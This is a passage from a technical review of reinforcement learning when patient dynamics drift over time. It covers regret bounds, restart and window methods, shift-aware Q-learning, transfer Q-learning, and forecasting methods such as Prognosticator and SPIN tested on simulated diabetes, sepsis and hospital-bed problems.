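The reverse case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Suppose 30% of patients in some state die on drug A and 40% on drug B, and doctors give everyone A. Then the disease changes so that 40% die on A and 30% on B, and doctors notice and switch everyone to B. Mortality is 30% before and after, so a predictor that ignores treatment stays perfectly calibrated, and monitoring its accuracy would not reveal the change. A policy learned from the old records would still recommend A, and if a hospital followed it, 10 more of every 100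 such patients would die.

Van Calster and colleagues note that if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them effectively, fewer of those patients have the predicted event, so the model seems to overestimate their risk. Retraining it on the new records would lower the predicted risk for similar patients. If doctors then stopped treating them because of the lower scores, more of them would have the event again.

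## What theory says about learning while dynamics change

No method can learn under every kind of change. Suppose a hospital has treated an infection with drugs A and B for years, and A has always worked better. In one future A stays better, and in another the microbe mutates tonight and B works better from tomorrow. The records up to today are identical in both futures, so an algorithm trained on them recommends A with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the algorithm recommends the worse drug at least half the time in one of the futures. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about evaluation. Under arbitrary change, a policy's future value could lie anywhere between the worst and the best possible outcome, regardless of the past data.

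Every guarantee in this field therefore depends on some limit to change. Theorists may assume a limit on how fast the dynamics change, how many times they jump, or how much they change in total, or they may assume that the change follows a known clock, such as hours since admission. In medicine, it matters whether the assumption is realistic and whether there are enough patients for the guarantee to be meaningful.

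### How far a policy's value can move

One natural limit is on how much the dynamics change from one episode to the next. Let $\varepsilon_P$ be the largest change in the transition probabilities for any state and action, added up over all next states. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest change in any expected reward, and $R_{\max}$ the largest size of a single reward. Chandak and colleagues prove that the value of any fixed policy then moves by at most $L$ per episode, where

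$$L=\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R .$$

If $\gamma=0.99$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\varepsilon_P=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_R=0$, then $L=0.99/0.0001\times 0.01=99$. The total discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100, a range of 200. Under the bound, a policy's value can change by up to 198 over two episodes and up to 297 over three. Because 297 exceeds the whole range, the bound guarantees nothing about the policy's value three episodes ahead, even if its value today is known exactly.

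The squared term in the denominator explains why such a small change matters. With $\gamma=0.99$, roughly the next 100 steps count. Drift can move the patient to a worse state at each of them, and each such move can affect all later rewards. For example, a stable patient who earns a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 100. Suppose drift then adds a 0.5% chance per step of permanent deterioration, after which every step earns −1. This moves 0.005 of probability from one next state to another, so $\varepsilon_P=0.01$. The patient's value falls to about 34, although few clinicians would notice a risk of 1 in 200 at any one step. Chandak and colleagues also construct a case in which the bound holds with equality, so tightening it requires further assumptions.

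Changes in dynamics affect a policy's value much less when episodes are short. In a sepsis stay with 13 decisions and a final reward of 1 or −1, the same change can move a policy's value by at most 13 × 0.01 = 0.13. A change of 0.01 per episode is very fast drift if each episode is a new patient, whereas 0.01 a year might be realistic. For longer horizons, Chandak and colleagues assume that each policy's value follows a smooth trend over time that forecasting methods can extrapolate, rather than assuming a limit on how much the dynamics change.

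### How much old data to keep

In the prompt example, a shorter window adapted faster but left fewer data. When drift is steady, this trade-off has a simple solution. Suppose an app estimates how far its users walk on days with a prompt by averaging the last $w$ weeks. It collects $n$ observations a week with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true average moves by $d$ a week. The noise contributes $\sigma^2/(nw)$ to the expected squared error. The average of a window describes its midpoint, so the estimate also lags about $w/2$ weeks behind, which contributes $(dw/2)^2$:

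$$\text{squared error}=\frac{\sigma^2}{nw}+\frac{d^2w^2}{4},\qquad\text{smallest when}\quad w^3=\frac{2\sigma^2}{nd^2}.$$

For $\sigma=2000$ steps, $n=100$ and $d=20$, this gives $w^3=200$, so the best window is about 6 weeks.

| Window (weeks) | Error from noise (steps) | Error from lag (steps) | Typical total error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 20 | 143 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 108 |
| 6 | 82 | 60 | 101 |
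| 8 | 71 | 80 | 107 |
| 12 | 58 | 120 | 133 |
| 26 | 39 | 260 | 263 |

Any window from 4 to 8 weeks does nearly as well as the best one, so a rough guess at the drift is enough. If the true drift were 40 steps a week, the 6-week window would have an error of about 145 steps, compared with 128 steps for the ideal window of under 4 weeks. Keeping half a year of data is much worse than using either window.

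At the best window, the typical error is $\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\,(2\sigma^2d/n)^{1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many observations a week. With fixed dynamics, it would take four times as many, or the same number a week for four times as long. Personal policies are difficult to learn because one user supplies few observations. A user who receives a prompt on half of all days supplies 3.5 a week, for which the best window is 18 weeks and the error is about 310 steps. That is more than the 300-step benefit of the prompt in the earlier example, and the app would still have to estimate how far the user walks without a prompt.

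The formula assumes steady drift. After a sudden jump, a 6-week window mixes old and new data for six weeks. Immediately discarding all data from before the jump would be better, but the app would have to detect the jump first.

### Dynamic regret and variation budgets

Online RL makes the problem harder because the learner's decisions determine which data it gets. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use a general setting in which the learner chooses a policy $\pi_t$ in each round $t$ and earns a reward between 0 and 1 with mean $f_t(\pi_t)$. When RL works in episodes, one round is a whole episode, such as one patient's stay. Dynamic regret, the loss against the best policy for each moment, then has a precise form:

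$$\text{dynamic regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{\pi}f_t(\pi)-f_t(\pi_t)\Big).$$

Theorists measure drift in two ways. They either count the periods of constant dynamics, here $J$, which is one more than the number of changes, or add up the size of all changes:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{\pi}\big|f_{t+1}(\pi)-f_t(\pi)\big|.$$

A *variation budget* is an assumed cap on the total change. *Non-Stationarity in RL*, an online explainer, defines separate budgets for the reward function and the transition probabilities. Separating them matters because a small change in transition probabilities can greatly change a policy's value, as with the stable patient above.

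Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the best achievable dynamic regret in most of the settings that Wei and Luo consider is

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\;\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}\right\}.$$

Even a learner that knows $J$ and $\Delta$ in advance cannot do better than this in the worst case. When changes are few, the average loss per round shrinks like $\sqrt{J/T}$, so the learner eventually does nearly as well as the best policy. But if the dynamics drift by an amount $v$ in every round, then $\Delta=vT$, and the average loss settles near $v^{1/3}$ however long the learner runs. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that regret must then grow in proportion to time unless the drift dies down.

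The same cube root appears in the window calculation, for the same reason. Under steady drift, a hospital's average loss does not disappear with time. The hospital can reduce it by pooling data with other hospitals whose patients drift in the same way, because more patients a month means less drift between one patient and the next. Eight times as many patients a month would halve the loss.

### Windows and scheduled restarts

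Sliding windows can be used in RL as well as for averages. *Non-Stationarity in RL* describes an algorithm by Cheung and colleagues (2020) that estimates rewards and transitions from only the last $W$ steps. It then considers every model of the dynamics that is consistent with those estimates and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. This is called *optimism*, and it is a common way to make a learner explore, because the learner tries actions that have little data but might be very good. Under drift, a window may mix data from different periods, and the plausible models can then make some states seem almost impossible to reach. Cheung and colleagues avoid this by widening the set of models, which makes the learner even more optimistic. The algorithm's regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, somewhat faster than the best possible rate.

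A restart is cruder. RestartQ-UCB is a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus to actions with few trials and divides its run into epochs. At the end of each epoch it erases everything it has learned. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ decisions per episode, a total of $T$ decisions and a variation budget $\Delta$, *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives the number of epochs as

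$$D=S^{-1/3}A^{-1/3}\Delta^{2/3}H^{-2/3}T^{1/3}.$$

The best number of epochs rises with the drift and falls with the number of states and actions, since the learner has to learn about all of them again after each restart. The sepsis data from the first section, with 100 clusters as states, 25 actions and 19,275 patients with 13 decisions each, give $D=0.84$ for $\Delta=1$. That is less than one epoch, so the learner should never restart. The data for each state and action are so scarce that discarding any would do more harm than the drift. With $\Delta=10$, the formula gives about four epochs of some 4,900 patients each.

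*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves an upper bound on the regret of RestartQ-UCB and a lower bound for all algorithms. Up to constants and logarithms they are

$$\underbrace{(SA\Delta)^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}}_{\text{no algorithm can do better}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{(SA\Delta)^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3}}_{\text{RestartQ-UCB achieves this}}.$$

These results assume a finite set of states. The basic version of RestartQ-UCB also requires a known budget, but a second version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, does not.

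When changes are rare, fixed schedules discard data that is still useful. According to Wei and Luo, restarting at fixed intervals, using a fixed window or discounting old data at a fixed rate gives regret of order $J^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best, even if $J$ is known. With one change in 10,000 rounds ($J = 2$), that is about 585, while $\sqrt{JT}$ is about 141. To close this gap, a learner must restart only when something has changed.

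### Restarting without knowing the drift

Nobody can tell a hospital in advance how much its patients will change. Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, needs no such figure. It takes an ordinary learning algorithm that works under fixed dynamics and runs many copies of it on different time scales:

1. Divide time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds.
2. In each block, start one copy of the algorithm that lasts for the whole block. Start shorter copies at random points within it, usually more of the very short ones than of the long ones.
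3. In each round, follow the shortest copy that covers it and pause the others.
4. After each round, run two tests for drift. If either detects a change, erase everything and begin again with a block of one round.

Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. One test checks whether actual rewards have fallen well below these estimates, as they would if a treatment stopped working. The other checks whether a copy has earned clearly more than the lowest estimate so far, which means that some policy has improved. A long-running copy would miss such an improvement because it has almost stopped trying the treatments that used to do badly. The short copies start without that history, so they try those treatments again.

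MASTER has optimal regret in theory, but Gerogiannis and colleagues show that its tests do not work on any realistic scale. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap that the test for improvement measures cannot exceed 1. The test triggers only when this gap passes a threshold, which over $T$ rounds is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2T+1)\ln T}{\sqrt T}.$$

For a million rounds, the threshold is 15.6, and the other test's threshold is 5.2. Neither can be reached. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that both tests can work only when $T$ is at least 1.24 billion. If each round is one patient, that is more than 60,000 times the size of the sepsis dataset. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for the simplest problem, a repeated choice between two options, the minimum rises to 143 billion. The regret guarantee is even weaker, because up to $4\times10^{14}$ rounds it exceeds $T$, the regret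 of a learner that loses everything in every round.

Below these numbers, MASTER effectively restarts at random. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' simulations of choices with sudden changes, it did worse than learners that restart when an established statistical test detects a change point. The cause is MASTER's conservative thresholds. A practical learner can use sharper tests, but it then usually needs stronger assumptions about how change occurs.

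### Patient numbers

The bounds for RestartQ-UCB are not much more encouraging. For the same sepsis problem, with rewards between 0 and 1 at every decision and a total drift of $\Delta=1$, the upper bound on regret over 19,275 patients is about 700,000, leaving out constants. The worst possible regret is only about 250,000. The upper bound guarantees an average loss of a tenth of its maximum only after about 420 million patients. Under the lower bound, no algorithm could guarantee this with fewer than about 33 million.

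The prompt example is far smaller, but one user is still too few for the bound to be useful. If 10,000 steps count as a reward of 1, then over 182 days with one change, $\sqrt{JT}$ is 19, or 190,000 steps, whereas choosing wrongly every day would lose only 50,400. If many users reversed their response in the same week and the app learned from all of them together, the bound per user would fall with the square root of their number. It would drop below 50,400 steps at 15 users and reach a tenth of that at about 1,400. A digital health study could recruit 1,400 people, but users who tire of prompts are unlikely to all do so in the same week.

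These figures describe the worst case, in which every combination of state and action can behave differently. Real patients are more predictable. Two patients with nearly the same blood pressure respond similarly, and a model that uses this similarity needs far less data. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports a large gap between the near-optimal theory of RestartQ-UCB and its actual performance, and suggests using the structure that most problems have. The bounds therefore don't rule out learning under drift in medicine, but they imply that a practical method must rely mostly on medical assumptions, which no regret theorem can check.

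### Exploration that cannot stop

When patient dynamics are fixed, a learner can try each treatment often enough to identify the best one and then almost stop experimenting. If the dynamics drift, it has to keep giving some patients the treatment that seems worse, because once nobody receives that treatment, the records look the same whether or not it has improved.

In a hypothetical example, drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B used to cure 50%. A hospital needs to give B to about 47 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that its cure rate has risen to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. If B has not changed, this check results in about five fewer cures. If B has improved and only 5% of patients receive it, the check takes 940 patients, and the 893 who receive A in the meantime lose 89 cures. Giving B to 20% of patients reduces that loss to 19 cures, but while B remains worse,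 the hospital loses the five cures four times as often. The right rate depends on how often the better drug changes, which nobody knows. Regret bounds also count only total losses, so five cures lost during a check count the same as five lost to an outdated policy, though an ethics committee may not consider them equal.

A common safeguard is to replace an existing policy only when the data show with 95% confidence that the new one is at least as good. This can fail badly if the test assumes fixed dynamics. Chandak and colleagues tried such a test on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests changed with the seasons. Without drift, the test never approved a worse policy. With slow drift, the failure rate was 19.8%, falling to 15.3% at twice that speed and 11.9% at three times. Fast drift made the data so erratic that the test seldom approved anything, whereas slow drift left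 the estimates looking reliable when they were already out of date. Slow change in patients is therefore not a reason to trust a safety test more.

### Shift-aware Q-learning and COVID-19 beds in Texas

Instead of restarting, a learner can explore more when something unexpected happens. Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the exploration bonus. In ordinary optimistic Q-learning, the bonus for an action shrinks with the number of times $t$ that the learner has tried it in a given state. After a sudden change, $t$ is still large, so the learner stays confident in values that are no longer right. Bui and colleagues divide the bonus by the likelihood of the latest transition:

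$$b_t=\frac{c}{p(s'\mid s,a)}\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota}{t}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\iota$ a logarithmic factor and $p$ an estimate from recent transitions, the last 100 in their experiments. If patients begin to respond in ways that were rare before, $p$ falls, the bonus grows and the learner tries other actions.

Bui and colleagues prove that for a single change over $K$ episodes, regret is at most of order $(1+\epsilon)\sqrt{H^5SAK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon$ is the error in estimating $1/p$. An ordinary learner may lose up to $H$ more in every episode after the change. The bound is weakest when $p$ is close to zero, as it should be just after a change, because a small error in $p$ then becomes a large error in $1/p$. The quality of the estimate also affected regret in a test on a 16-state grid with two changes over 60,000 episodes. Total regret was 5,954 when the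 estimate used the last 100 transitions, 7,007 with 10 and 8,943 with only one, compared with 8,951 for ordinary Q-learning.

The medical test is a simulation of 40 Texas hospitals over 1,274 days between 2020 and 2024. Each day the algorithm sees how many COVID-19 patients and other patients every hospital has, and decides where to send the new COVID-19 arrivals. Its reward falls by one for each patient above a hospital's capacity. The number of COVID-19 patients in hospital $i$ follows

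$$y_{i,t+1}=\beta_i\,y_{i,t}+a_{i,t+1},$$

where $a_{i,t+1}$ is the number of new patients sent there and $\beta_i$ is roughly the share of current patients who stay another day. Bui and colleagues estimated $\beta_i$ from federal hospital data. Halfway through, on day 637, they changed the dynamics by giving all hospitals the same $\beta$. Until then, their method and a neural-network learner with the ordinary bonus had the lowest regret of the methods tested. After the change, the estimated likelihood fell as intended, and the shift-aware method had clearly lower regret than the other.

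The result shows that the bonus can respond to an abrupt change in a problem of realistic size. The change was artificial, though, and easy to detect because it affected every hospital on the same day. Real lengths of stay changed over months with new variants and treatments. The simulation counts patients above capacity but doesn't model survival, so it doesn't test Bui and colleagues' suggestion that their method could save more lives.

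The method also seems unlikely to suit drug treatment. Trying an unusual dose can harm a patient, whereas sending a patient to a different hospital with free beds is fairly harmless. The bonus also grows after any unlikely outcome, even when the dynamics have not changed. If a drug causes a severe reaction in 1 patient in 100, $p$ is small when that reaction occurs, so the update adds a large bonus to the drug's estimated value.

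### A separate Q-function for each stage

Offline RL avoids the dangers of exploration, and for drift within an episode it has a well-established solution. *Backward induction* learns one Q-function per decision stage, starting from the last:

1. At the final stage $T$, fit a regression that predicts the reward from the state and action. Call it $\hat Q_T$.
2. At stage $T-1$, compute for each patient the target $y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q_T(s',a')$, and fit a separate regression $\hat Q_{T-1}$ to these targets.
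3. Continue in the same way back to the first stage.

Each regression uses data from its own stage, so the policy can recommend fluid early in a sepsis stay and withhold it later from patients with the same vital signs. A single Q-function for all stages would average the early and late responses to fluid.

Backward induction, like adding time to the state, works only with a clock that restarts for each patient, such as hours since admission or the number of chemotherapy cycles. If the dynamics changed in 2015, it would still average over the periods before and after the change.

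Fitting a separate regression for each stage also leaves less data for each one. The sepsis dataset has 100 states and 25 actions, with about 100 decisions per state-action pair. Dividing these evenly over 13 stages leaves fewer than eight per pair at each stage and increases standard errors by a factor of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. This illustrates Kallus and Uehara's result that the error shrinks with the number of decisions when dynamics are fixed, but only with the number of patients when dynamics change. Errors also accumulate because the targets at each stage contain the errors from all later stages.

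### Borrowing data from other patients

Data from another group of patients can make up for part of this loss. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chai, Chen and Fan, 2025) aims to learn a policy for a small *target* group with the help of a large *source* group. Pooling the two groups does not work. In an ordinary regression, a second regression can correct for differences in outcomes between the groups. But in RL, the regression target $y$ for source patients also includes the value of future treatment, which depends on how those patients progress and what would be best for them later.

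Chai and colleagues therefore recalculate the targets for source patients as if their future were that of the target group:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\omega\,\max_{a'}\hat Q^{\text{target}}_{t+1}(s',a'),\qquad \omega=\frac{p_t^{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)}{p_t^{\text{source}}(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

The weight $\omega$ corrects for differences in dynamics. If 60% of the target group improve after a certain dose but only 40% of the source group do, a source patient who improved gets a weight of 1.5 and one who did not gets 0.67. After weighting, the two groups differ on average only in the immediate reward. The algorithm fits a first Q-function to the recalculated source data, then adds a correction estimated from the target patients.

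Source data improve the estimate of $\hat Q_{t+1}$, which makes the targets at stage $t$ more accurate for both groups, and this improvement carries back to the first stage. The dynamics can differ at every stage. In theory, the method helps when the source group is much larger and the differences between the groups are simpler to learn than the Q-function. Once the target group is large enough, it is better to ignore the source data, much as the window in the app example should shrink when more observations arrive each week.

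Chai and colleagues prove an error bound, but it grows exponentially with the number of remaining stages. Their sepsis experiment has five stages and nine possible treatments. Without discounting, the bound at the first stage therefore multiplies the estimation errors by at least 4 × 18⁴, or about 420,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. They regard the exponential growth as unavoidable without further assumptions.

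The sepsis experiment used 20,943 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, with female patients as the source and male patients as the target. Neural-network simulators fitted to each group generated 10,000 source patients and between 100 and 500 target patients. Policies learned with transfer earned substantially more reward in the simulated male group than policies learned from male patients alone. The transfer policies' results hardly changed as the number of target patients rose from 100 to 500.

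This is promising for small groups, but the test was easy. The simulated target patients received treatments at random, which removes the confounding found in real records, and each patient's state consisted of only three numbers. The near-identical results also suggest that the best policy may have been almost the same for both sexes, leaving little to correct. In Chai and colleagues' other experiment, an artificial problem with two stages, the best policy was the same for the source and target, because they differed only in one coefficient, which changed the reward by the same amount whichever action the learner chose.

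A hospital could in principle use the same method for calendar drift, with patients from earlier years as the source and this year's patients as the target, though Chai and colleagues did not test this. The weights $\omega$ would depend on dynamics estimated from this year's patients, and very few of those patients would be available just after a sudden change.

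## Forecasting a policy's future performance in simulated patients

Windows and restarts react to drift only after it has affected the data. To act earlier, forecasting methods estimate how well each policy would have done on each past day, extend the trend and choose the policy with the best forecast. Experimenting with insulin doses on people is dangerous, so researchers have tested these methods on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes.

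### A simulated patient whose insulin sensitivity drifts

The tests use an open-source version of the Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus Simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Its differential equations describe how meals raise a virtual patient's blood glucose and how insulin lowers it. One episode is one day of 1,440 one-minute steps, and the aim is to minimise the combined risk from high and low glucose. The policy sets two numbers, $CF$ and $CR$, in a standard dosing rule:

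$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{current glucose}-\text{target glucose}}{CF}+\frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

$CF$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and $CR$ is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. Suppose a patient with $CF=40$ and $CR=12$ has a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and a target of 120, and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. The rule gives 2 + 5 = 7 units. If the patient's insulin sensitivity then rises by a quarter, one unit lowers glucose by 50 and covers 15 grams, so the right dose is 5.6 units. The old settings give 1.4 units too many, enough to lower glucose to a dangerous 50 mg/dL, 70 below the target. At present a doctor chooses these numbers for each patient and must readjust them as the patient changes.

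Researchers make the virtual patient drift by moving body parameters, such as insulin sensitivity and the rate of glucose absorption, back and forth between two settings already in the simulator. A "speed" controls how fast the parameters move, and at speed zero the patient never changes. The drift is passive, meaning that the doses don't affect it.

This kind of drift is easier to forecast than many of the changes in real patients, because the simulated patient keeps returning to conditions already in the algorithm's data. The insulin needs of newly diagnosed children, for example, more than double over four years and do not follow such a cycle.

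### Prognosticator and the negative weights

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, introduced the drifting simulator together with a method called Prognosticator. It never models the patient's body. It reduces all the changes in the body to their effect on one number, the total reward that a policy would earn in a day:

1. Run the current policy for a few days and store every action with the probability of choosing it.
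2. For a possible new policy $\pi$, use importance sampling to estimate the reward $\hat J_i(\pi)$ that it would have earned on each past day $i$.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates by least squares, with the day number as the only input.
4. Read off the curve's forecast for the next few days.
5. Adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the forecast, repeat steps 2 to 4 with the adjusted policy, and after a set number of adjustments return to step 1.

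With least squares, the forecast for day $k+1$ is a weighted sum of the past estimates,

$$\hat J_{k+1}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\zeta_i\,\hat J_i(\pi),$$

where the weights $\zeta_i$ depend only on the type of curve and the number of days. Some of them are negative. For a straight line through four days, they are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose policy A would have earned 10, 9, 8 and 7 on those days, and policy B 3, 4, 5 and 6. A did better every day, so any average with positive weights prefers A, even one that counts only the last day. But the straight line forecasts 6 for A and 7 for B. B's poor start counts in its favour because it makes the rise steeper.

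When Prognosticator fits a straight line, the negative weights fall on roughly the oldest third of the days. It normally fits a Fourier curve, a sum of cosine waves, which can follow trends that rise and fall, and the weights then change sign several times over the past. In the recommender task, one of Prognosticator's other two test problems, a straight line performed poorly, while Fourier and polynomial curves worked.

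The weights always add up to 1, so the forecast is still right on average if the patient is not changing. But with many days of equally noisy estimates, a straight-line forecast has about four times the variance of a plain average, so a clinic would need about four times as many days for the same precision. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues suggest there is little reason not to use the method whenever drift is possible. That recommendation seems too strong for a patient who supplies one episode a day.

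### Why only the weighted version worked for diabetes

The estimates are especially imprecise in the diabetes task because the two dosing parameters can take any value in a range. Suppose the current policy draws a parameter from a normal distribution four times a day, and the new policy draws from the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation. The importance weights then vary so much that 2,000 days of data are only as informative as about 37 days collected under the new policy. On most days the parameters are unlikely under the new policy, so the estimated reward is close to zero whatever happened to the patient, and a curve fitted to these estimates mostly follows noise.

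A second version of Prognosticator uses weighted least squares instead. Let $G_i$ be the reward that the patient actually earned on day $i$, $\rho_i$ the importance weight for the whole day and $\phi(i)$ the values of the cosine waves on that day. The method chooses the coefficients $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i\,\big(G_i-\phi(i)\,c\big)^2 .$$

If a day's doses were unlike those the new policy would give, that day now has almost no influence on the curve, whereas the ordinary version would count it as a day with a reward near zero. The change introduces some bias but greatly reduces the variance.

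Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues compared both versions of Prognosticator with two simpler learners. Online fine-tuning adjusts the policy using only the latest data, and pooled learning maximises average performance over all past days. In the diabetes simulator, the weighted version did well at every speed of drift. The ordinary version was no better than pooled learning, and fine-tuning did badly throughout because it discarded too much data. In the two tasks without continuous actions, recommending products and steering towards a moving target, both versions coped with drift better than the simpler learners, but pooled learning was best when nothing changed.

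Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues tried 2,000 random combinations of *hyperparameters* for every algorithm in every task and reported only the best result, with ten runs per combination for diabetes. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before learning starts, such as the size of each adjustment. A real patient could not go through 2,000 trial treatments to find the right ones. Choosing the best result can also overstate performance, because some of it may be luck. If all 2,000 combinations were equally good, the best ten-run average would still be expected to lie about 3.4 standard errors above the true value. All the algorithms were selected in the same way, so this does not obviously explain their ranking, though it favours those with noisier results.

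The choice matters because Prognosticator is sensitive to one hyperparameter in particular, the size of a bonus for randomness in the policy. The policy adapts slowly if the bonus is too large, but if the bonus is too small, the policy nearly stops varying its doses, which makes later importance sampling estimates unreliable.

A separate team tested Prognosticator outside medicine, with less favourable results. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, simulated a recommender system with eight seasons a year and used the first year's data to predict the second. Prognosticator's forecasts were far off in the first two seasons. In the third, the policy it learned did worse than policies from methods that ignore drift. A year of data contains each season only once, so a curve fitted to it can't capture how the seasons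 repeat. Shimizu and colleagues propose a method that assumes they do. To predict a given season, it gives extra weight to past data from the same season and uses a regression model to correct for other changes.

They also trained policies on a month of records from a video app and evaluated them on the following month. Prognosticator scored 1.39 on average, their own method 1.67 and a plain regression that ignores drift 1.48. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was about 0.6 for the first two, so the gap between them is about one standard error. Each recommendation in these tests is a single decision without later consequences, which should make importance sampling easier than in a day of insulin dosing. Prognosticator's difficulties are therefore a bad sign for its use in medicine, although a curve should be easier to fit to a patient whose parameters oscillate many times than to a single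 year of data.

### Testing a new prescription before using it

Prognosticator switches to whichever policy has the best forecast, even if the forecast is very uncertain. SPIN, from the work in which Chandak and colleagues proved the Lipschitz bound on a policy's value, adds a safety test. It starts from a prescription that a doctor has chosen and replaces it only on strong evidence:

1. Collect data with the current policy and split them into a training set and a test set.
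2. Use the training set to search for a candidate policy. For each policy, compute a confidence interval for its forecast performance, and choose the policy with the highest lower limit.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower limit for the candidate's future performance and an upper limit for the current policy's.
4. Switch only if the candidate's lower limit is above the current policy's upper limit. Otherwise keep the current policy and collect more data.

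The test set has to be separate because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck, and testing them on the data used in the search would not reveal this. SPIN also forecasts the current policy's performance, since the doctor's prescription becomes outdated as the patient changes. Each limit has an error rate of 2.5%, so SPIN should approve a worse policy at most 5% of the time.

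The confidence interval is difficult to compute because a patient has only one history, and the estimates for some days are much noisier than for others. SPIN uses the *wild bootstrap*, which generates alternative histories by randomly flipping the signs of the errors around the fitted curve. Suppose the estimates for four days are 3, 6, 5 and 8. The best straight line passes through 3.4, 4.8, 6.2 and 7.6, so the errors are −0.4, 1.2, −1.2 and 0.4, and the forecast for day five is 9. Flipping the signs of the last two errors gives a new history of 3, 6, 7.4 and 7.2, which raises the forecast to 9.4. Over all 16 combinations of signs, the forecast ranges from 7.8 to 10.2. Each error stays on its own day and keeps its size, so noisy days stay noisy and the order of events is preserved. SPIN also rescales the forecasts by their estimated standard errors before it computes the limits. Its safety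 test uses 500 such histories.

Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches the intended level as the number of days grows, but coverage is not guaranteed with limited data. The proof assumes that a Fourier curve can describe the trend, that past actions had known and sufficiently large probabilities, and that the daily records are independent.

### Slow drift and false confidence

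The comparison method for SPIN was the safety test that approved worse policies more often under slow drift than under fast drift. Like SPIN, it uses confidence intervals, but for a policy's average past performance. The table gives the results for the recommender task. A violation means the policy in use was worse than the original policy, and the gain is the normalised improvement over the original policy.

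| Speed of drift | Violations, SPIN | Violations, test assuming no drift | Violations, forecast without a safety test | Gain, SPIN | Gain, test assuming no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The test that assumes no drift becomes safer at higher speeds because noisier data make it approve fewer changes, good ones included.

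Without a safety test, the forecasting method still used a worse policy about 38 to 40% of the time under drift. SPIN stayed much closer to the 5% target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. One possible reason is that SPIN reuses test data in later tests to save data, so the tests are not fully independent. Another is that its curves had only a few terms and could not follow every trend exactly.

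In the diabetes simulator, Chandak and colleagues started from a dosing rule that was nearly optimal for the patient on the first day. SPIN's violation rate stayed near 5%, while the test that assumed no drift was safe for an unchanging patient but failed far more often than intended when the patient drifted slowly. The average gain over the original prescription was similar for both, because the test that assumed no drift sometimes found better doses than SPIN but the harm from its bad choices cancelled the benefit. Comparing average reward alone would therefore have missed the difference in safety.

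The diabetes result is more convincing than Prognosticator's in one respect, because it averages over 1,000 hyperparameter combinations instead of reporting the best, and so shows what a user with no special knowledge could expect. SPIN also worked even though it assumes a Fourier curve, which the simulated patient's response to the oscillating parameters follows only roughly.

However, "safe" here means only that a policy's expected daily reward under current conditions is at least as high as the original prescription's. A poor policy can pass this test if the patient has changed so much that the original prescription now does badly. The test also sets no separate limit on severe low glucose, so a policy could pass with more dangerous lows if its reward improved enough on other days.

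### Drift that the treatment causes

Prognosticator and SPIN both assume passive drift. If a treatment becomes less effective with repeated use, as opioids do, both methods model the decline as if it would have happened anyway. Chandak and colleagues built OPEN, an off-policy evaluation method, to handle active drift, which the treatment itself causes, as well as mixtures of the two.

A hospital might want to know how a high-dose opioid policy would perform for a hypothetical patient whose doctors mostly give low doses. An analyst who simply fits a trend to the records would poorly estimate both how much relief a high dose would have given on day 5 and how much it would have given on day 6 if the patient had also received a high dose on day 5 and so become more tolerant. A trend fitted only to estimates of the first kind would reflect the slow growth of tolerance under low doses, so the forecast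 for high doses would be too optimistic.

OPEN uses importance sampling for both. For the relief on a given day, it reweights that day's records to resemble the new policy, which gives the estimate $\hat J_i(\pi)$. For the change from one day to the next, it multiplies the next day's estimate by the importance weight $\rho_i$ of the day before:

$$\text{target for day } i+1=\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}(\pi).$$

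OPEN gives more weight to days on which the doctors acted as the new policy would, and to the tolerance that resulted. It then fits a regression that predicts one day's performance from that of earlier days, and applies it repeatedly to forecast further ahead.

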